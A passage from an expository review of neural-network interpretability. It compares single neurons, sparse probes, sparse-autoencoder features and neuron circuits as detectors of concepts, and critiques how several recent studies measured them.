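One way to find such combinations is to train a classifier on a small group of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) with *k-sparse probes*, linear classifiers that may use only $k$ neurons. To choose the neurons, one computes for each neuron $j$ the difference between its average activation with and without the concept,

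$$a_j = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\right|,$$

and keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest difference. Because of the absolute value, a neuron whose activation drops counts as much as one whose activation rises. If a probe with one neuron does as well as a probe with 64, a single neuron is enough to detect the concept. If the score keeps rising with $k$, the concept is spread out. Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers of Pythia models represented many features with combinations of neurons, while the middle layers had what looked like dedicated neurons for broader properties of a text.

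*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, ICML 2026) applied the method to 12 newer models to find out whether mixture-of-experts models have cleaner neurons. Each block of a mixture-of-experts model has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends every token to a few of them. In ordinary models, called dense models, every token passes through the same MLP in each block.

The 58 concepts were parts of speech and properties of LaTeX, code and ordinary text. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept. They trained probes with 1 to 64 neurons on three quarters of the tokens, computed the F1 score on the rest, and kept the best layer. F1 was clearly lower with one neuron than with many in the dense models, but in the mixture models one neuron often did almost as well as 64.

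The gap was wider in models that route each token to a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B uses a quarter of its experts for each token and had the least clean neurons of the mixture models, though they were still cleaner than those of the dense models. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 6%, and its neurons were among the cleanest. Total size doesn't explain the difference, since OLMoE-1B-7B also had cleaner neurons than OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses seven times as many parameters per token.

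This result is encouraging for counting single neurons, but the comparison may overstate how well the mixture models do. Herbst and colleagues score each expert only on the tokens its router sends to it, on the grounds that this measures the representation inside the expert. They acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. But the 5,000 tokens are balanced before this filtering, so an expert may receive mostly tokens with the concept. If 95% of its tokens have the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept has an F1 of 0.97.

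The filter also leaves few test tokens per expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of 48 layers and uses 8 per token, so an average expert receives about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, and 78 of those are for testing. If every expert had a probe that was right 90% of the time, about one in 3,700 would get all 78 right by luck, and there are 6,144 experts to choose from. A near-perfect F1 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if the best expert is chosen using the same test tokens that are used to score it. A dense model has only a few dozen layers to choose from and many more test tokens for each.

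Rebalancing each expert's tokens and choosing the expert on separate data would shrink both effects. I expect some of the advantage to remain, because the trend with the share of experts is regular, but how much is uncertain.

Herbst and colleagues also treated a whole expert as the unit. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each expert, and another model used the description to distinguish texts that activate that expert from texts that activate other experts. Most descriptions reached an F1 above 0.8. Most experts had narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than whole subjects, such as biology. A list of nouns like the 2020 one would miss most of these tasks.

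### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labelled examples of each concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead looks for useful directions without any labels. It is a small network with two layers, which researchers train on the activations at one place in a model. Its first layer turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of *feature* values,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer tries to rebuild the vector by adding up one direction $d_i$ per feature:

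$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from few features. For the two-neuron model above, a good SAE would have three features, one along each direction. A sentence about C gives readings of −0.5, −0.5 and 1, and ReLU turns these into 0, 0 and 1, which removes the interference.

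A feature produces one number per token, just like a neuron, so the 2020 search could score it the same way. But features come from a separate network trained after the language model. A count of features therefore depends on both.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, so they could not have been detecting spelling alone. "Dead" features, which never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, made up 2% of the smallest SAE, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, leaving about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features.

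### Word senses in SAE features

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, ICLR 2025) tested whether SAE features separate the meanings of a word. The test used 1,112 pairs of sentences from an existing dataset, with the same word in both sentences of a pair. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. In one pair with different meanings, "space" is where astronauts walk in one sentence and a gap between teeth in the other.

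For each sentence, they find the SAE feature with the highest activation at the target word. The answer for a pair of sentences is "same meaning" if both have the same strongest feature, and "different meaning" otherwise. *Recall* is the share of same-meaning pairs that get the answer "same meaning", and *specificity* is the share of different-meaning pairs that get the answer "different meaning". *Precision* is the share of "same meaning" answers that are correct.

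The table shows their results for three publicly available SAEs. The last two rows are reference points for an SAE whose strongest feature is always the same for a given word and for one whose strongest feature is random.

| SAE trained on | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
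| Gemma 2 2B | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| always the same feature | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| random feature | 0.50 | about 0 | 0.50 | about 0 | about 1 |

On GPT-2 small, the strongest feature stays the same in 62% of pairs with different meanings. The other two SAEs have accuracies practically at chance, given a standard error of about 0.015 on 1,112 pairs. Their F1 scores are lower than that of an SAE that always gives the same answer. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that SAE settings need separate tuning for each model.

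Their comparison with raw activations uses a different measure. For pairs with different meanings, they computed the cosine distance between the two activation vectors and between the two lists of SAE features. The distances were small for the activation vectors and larger for the feature lists. They conclude that the model's activations hardly distinguish the meanings, whereas the SAE does.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because cosine distance depends heavily on what all the vectors have in common. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of only 0.02, even though the second neuron separates them perfectly. Larger distances also help only if pairs with the *same* meaning stay close together, and random features would be far apart whether the meanings matched or not. Running the same test on the strongest raw neuron would be a fairer comparison. The closest result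 to that baseline is from an SAE trained without the activity penalty, which did worse than the normal SAE on accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

Specificity rose from about the sixth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. In the fourth layer, it was higher for an SAE trained on the attention module's output than for SAEs trained on the MLP's output or the residual stream. Minegishi and colleagues take these results as evidence that deeper layers and attention help to separate meanings. This is plausible, but random features have almost perfect specificity, as they point out, and the attention SAE had a lower F1 than the other two. Its strongest feature may change more often regardless of what the word means. The deepest public SAE, from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, also has the lowest specificity in the table, though it belongs to a different model.

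In the 2020 homograph results, too, the earliest layers are poor at separating senses. But the two success rates are not comparable. GPT-2 large acquired only 10 of 297 homographs, but the threshold of 0.985 required an almost perfect ranking of hundreds of sentences. Each decision in the SAE test involves only two sentences, so 38% is much easier to reach. The SAE test is harder in another respect, because it uses the most active feature instead of searching for the best one. A feature for outer space doesn't count if it is only the second most active at "space".

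The strongest feature can also reflect spelling. Minegishi and colleagues found that the strongest feature promoted the tokens "flight" and "gravity" for "space" in the sense of outer space, and "Layout" and "vacated" for "space" in the sense of a gap. But for "ball" in the sense of a dance, the top tokens were "oons" and "istics", the endings of "balloons" and "ballistics".

### The best feature for each concept

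Games make it easier to measure what an SAE misses, because the board supplies exact labels. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two small transformers, one trained on lists of chess moves and the other on lists of Othello moves. The concepts are facts about the current position, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these facts, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. The models receive only the moves, so they have to infer these facts from them.

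Their *coverage* measure takes the best feature for each concept, like the 2020 count:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\; \max_{i,\,t}\; F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

Here $G$ is the set of concepts, and $\phi_{i,t}$ treats feature $i$ as "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. Coverage is the average of the best scores, whereas the 2020 count is the number that pass a threshold. A coverage of 0.5 could mean that half the concepts have a perfect feature, or that all of them have a mediocre one.

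A second measure, *board reconstruction*, combines features. For each fact, it first uses 1,000 games to find all features that, when on, indicate the fact correctly at least 95% of the time. On another 1,000 games, it predicts that the fact is true whenever any of these features is on.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
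| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The linear probes, one trained for each fact, show that the model represents nearly all of the facts as directions. The best single features capture only about half as much by this measure. Groups of features do far better, probably because many features detect a piece only in certain common arrangements, so several together cover most cases. Part of the difference comes from averaging, though. Coverage gives a king on an unusual square as much weight as a pawn on its starting square, while reconstruction averages over positions, so the unusual square hardly affects it.

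*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses the same coverage measure for chess, but nobody has an exact list of what a model represents for ordinary language.

Templeton and colleagues tried a small list of this kind. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of London's boroughs when asked, but the SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. They also found that how large an SAE must be to have a feature for a concept depends systematically on how often the concept occurs. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept, and so is a missing neuron.

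Later evaluations strengthened the evidence for a gap between features and probes. Feldhus and Kopf cite 2025 results in which SAEs did worse than linear probes. This is perhaps unsurprising, since probes are trained with labels and SAEs aren't, but it means the best single feature can seriously understate what a model represents.

### Concepts that need several features

A study from June 2026 asks which concepts a single feature can pick out at all. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set $C$ of points in activation space and write $D$ for all the other data points. A feature with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary. One such feature can separate the concept from everything else exactly when

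$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing,$$

where $\mathrm{Conv}$ is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains the points, and the bar adds the region's edge. If several features have to be active together, the condition is weaker:

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing.$$

Temperature is a simple one-dimensional example. Suppose "mild" days are 15 to 20 degrees, and all other days in the data are below 10 or above 25. No single boundary isolates the mild days, but two features together do, one active above 12 degrees and the other below 23. No number of features that must all be active can pick out "extreme" days, meaning either cold or hot, because their convex hull includes the mild days. The reconstruction rule for board games could pick out the extreme days, because it needs only one feature to be active.

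These theorems are about whether suitable features could exist, not whether training finds them. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on two sets of embeddings, which are vectors that other networks produce for pictures and for review sentences. The 15 concepts were ten kinds of picture and five levels of star rating. For each concept, they ranked the features by F1 and required the top $N$ to be active together.

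Of the 15 concepts, 13 had their best F1 with more than one ReLU feature. For tench, a kind of fish, F1 rose from 0.446 with one feature to 0.768 with five. For one-star reviews, it rose only from 0.541 with one to 0.590 with three.

Single features did better in another type of SAE, Top-K, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each input and sets the others to zero. Across both types, 12 of the 15 concepts had their best score with a single Top-K feature. Such a feature is active only when it is among the $k$ strongest, so the other features supply some of the boundaries that a ReLU feature lacks. In the word-sense test, however, Minegishi and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs had higher F1 scores than Top-K SAEs. The type that gives the higher count may depend on the concepts and the scoring method.

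Zhang and colleagues also examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of tokens as concepts. For each letter, they took the most selective feature active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these features roughly matched their letter. The one for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", as if it detected a "b" near the start. A rule describing this feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The same kind of error could have gone unnoticed in the 2020 scores.

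Features can also have unexpected gaps. In one SAE, the feature for tokens that start with "s" missed 682 of them, and 306 of those activated a feature for the fragment "st" instead. This is called *feature absorption*. A count that uses only the best feature for each concept would give "s" a poor score, even though the SAE has features for most of the missed tokens.

### The case for neurons

Neurons avoid some of these problems because they are part of the model. An SAE only approximates the model's activations. Those of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. A concept in that remainder has no feature, however much it affects the model.

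In January 2026, Arora and colleagues challenged the belief that one needs SAEs to describe a computation with few units. They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The parents", after which the model has to prefer "are" to "is". A *circuit* is a set of units that produces this preference largely on its own. To test one, they replace every unit outside it with its average value and compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

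where $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, and $\varnothing$ means that all units have their average values. A perfect circuit scores 1.

Earlier comparisons used the MLP's outputs, which correspond to Bproj. Arora and colleagues instead used the values in the middle of the MLP, after the nonlinear function, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They explain this with the same architectural argument that favours layer B over Bproj. A better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with SAE features. About 200 of the 458,752 neurons in the model's MLPs then gave almost perfect faithfulness.

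This fits the large number of detectors that the 2020 study found in layer B, but the two findings concern different properties. A circuit of 200 neurons can be faithful even if no neuron in it detects "plural subject" well, because the neurons act together. Choosing between "is" and "are" is also a simple grammatical task. Arora and colleagues studied a task with more steps, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons, rather than single neurons, for separate steps such as getting from the city to the state.

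### Larger dictionaries and fair comparisons

Adding features to an SAE while leaving the old ones unchanged can raise the best-unit score for a concept but never lower it, because the score is now the maximum of a longer list. The count of acquired concepts can therefore increase even though the language model is the same. Chance accounts for only a small part of this increase. With 100 sentences of each kind, going from 414,720 random candidates to 34 million raises the best ROC area expected by chance only from about 0.69 to 0.72.

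The larger effect of a bigger dictionary is that it has room for narrower features. Training rewards an SAE most for features it can use often, so the SAE tends to cover common concepts first. If a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words, reaching concepts half as common takes twice as many features. A large enough SAE could have a feature for each keyword in the 2020 list and cover almost all of the sense concepts.

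Karvonen and colleagues found higher coverage with 8,192 features than with 4,096 and interpreted this as an improvement that older measures had missed. It is an improvement if the goal is a good SAE, but this effect of SAE size is a source of error when comparing two language models. Retraining a larger SAE from scratch can also lower some scores. If a feature for "chair" splits into one for office chairs and one for kitchen chairs, each covers only some of the positive examples, so the best single feature scores lower.

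Groups of neurons inflate a count even more easily. GPT-2 large has about 86 billion pairs of units. A linear classifier with 1,280 inputs can generally separate any 1,281 sentences perfectly, even if the labels are random. With about 1,500 sentences for an average concept, a classifier on a few thousand units would "acquire" practically every concept on its training sentences.

A fair comparison therefore has to score every kind of unit on sentences that weren't used to choose it or to train a probe. It should also repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels, to show how much of the score comes from having many candidates. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, correct for the number of candidates with a formula instead. They searched a model built for tabular data and multiplied each p-value by twice the number of neuron-concept pairs. After this correction,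 the best pair was no longer significant for two of their four tasks. One of those pairs involved the neuron that ranked first for its concept, but some neuron would rank first even if none detected the concept.

The neurons and SAE features being compared should come from the same layer and be equal in number. If an SAE has ten times as many features as the layer has neurons, one can count the concepts covered by several random tenths of the features and average the counts, or plot the count against the number of candidates for both neurons and features. An equally large set of random directions, each with a ReLU, would show how much the count rises just from having more directions. An SAE trained on a model with random weights would show how much of the count comes from the text. Linear probes on the same layer give a rough upper limit on what any single direction could reach.

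The 297 homograph concepts would make the best test set for this, because a unit can't pass by detecting the keyword alone. If SAE features did better on held-out sentences than an equal number of neurons or random directions, the features would capture something about word senses that single neurons don't. If probes with 5 or 10 neurons did as well as the features, small groups of neurons would encode the senses, and the 2020 search would have missed them only because it tested one neuron at a time.
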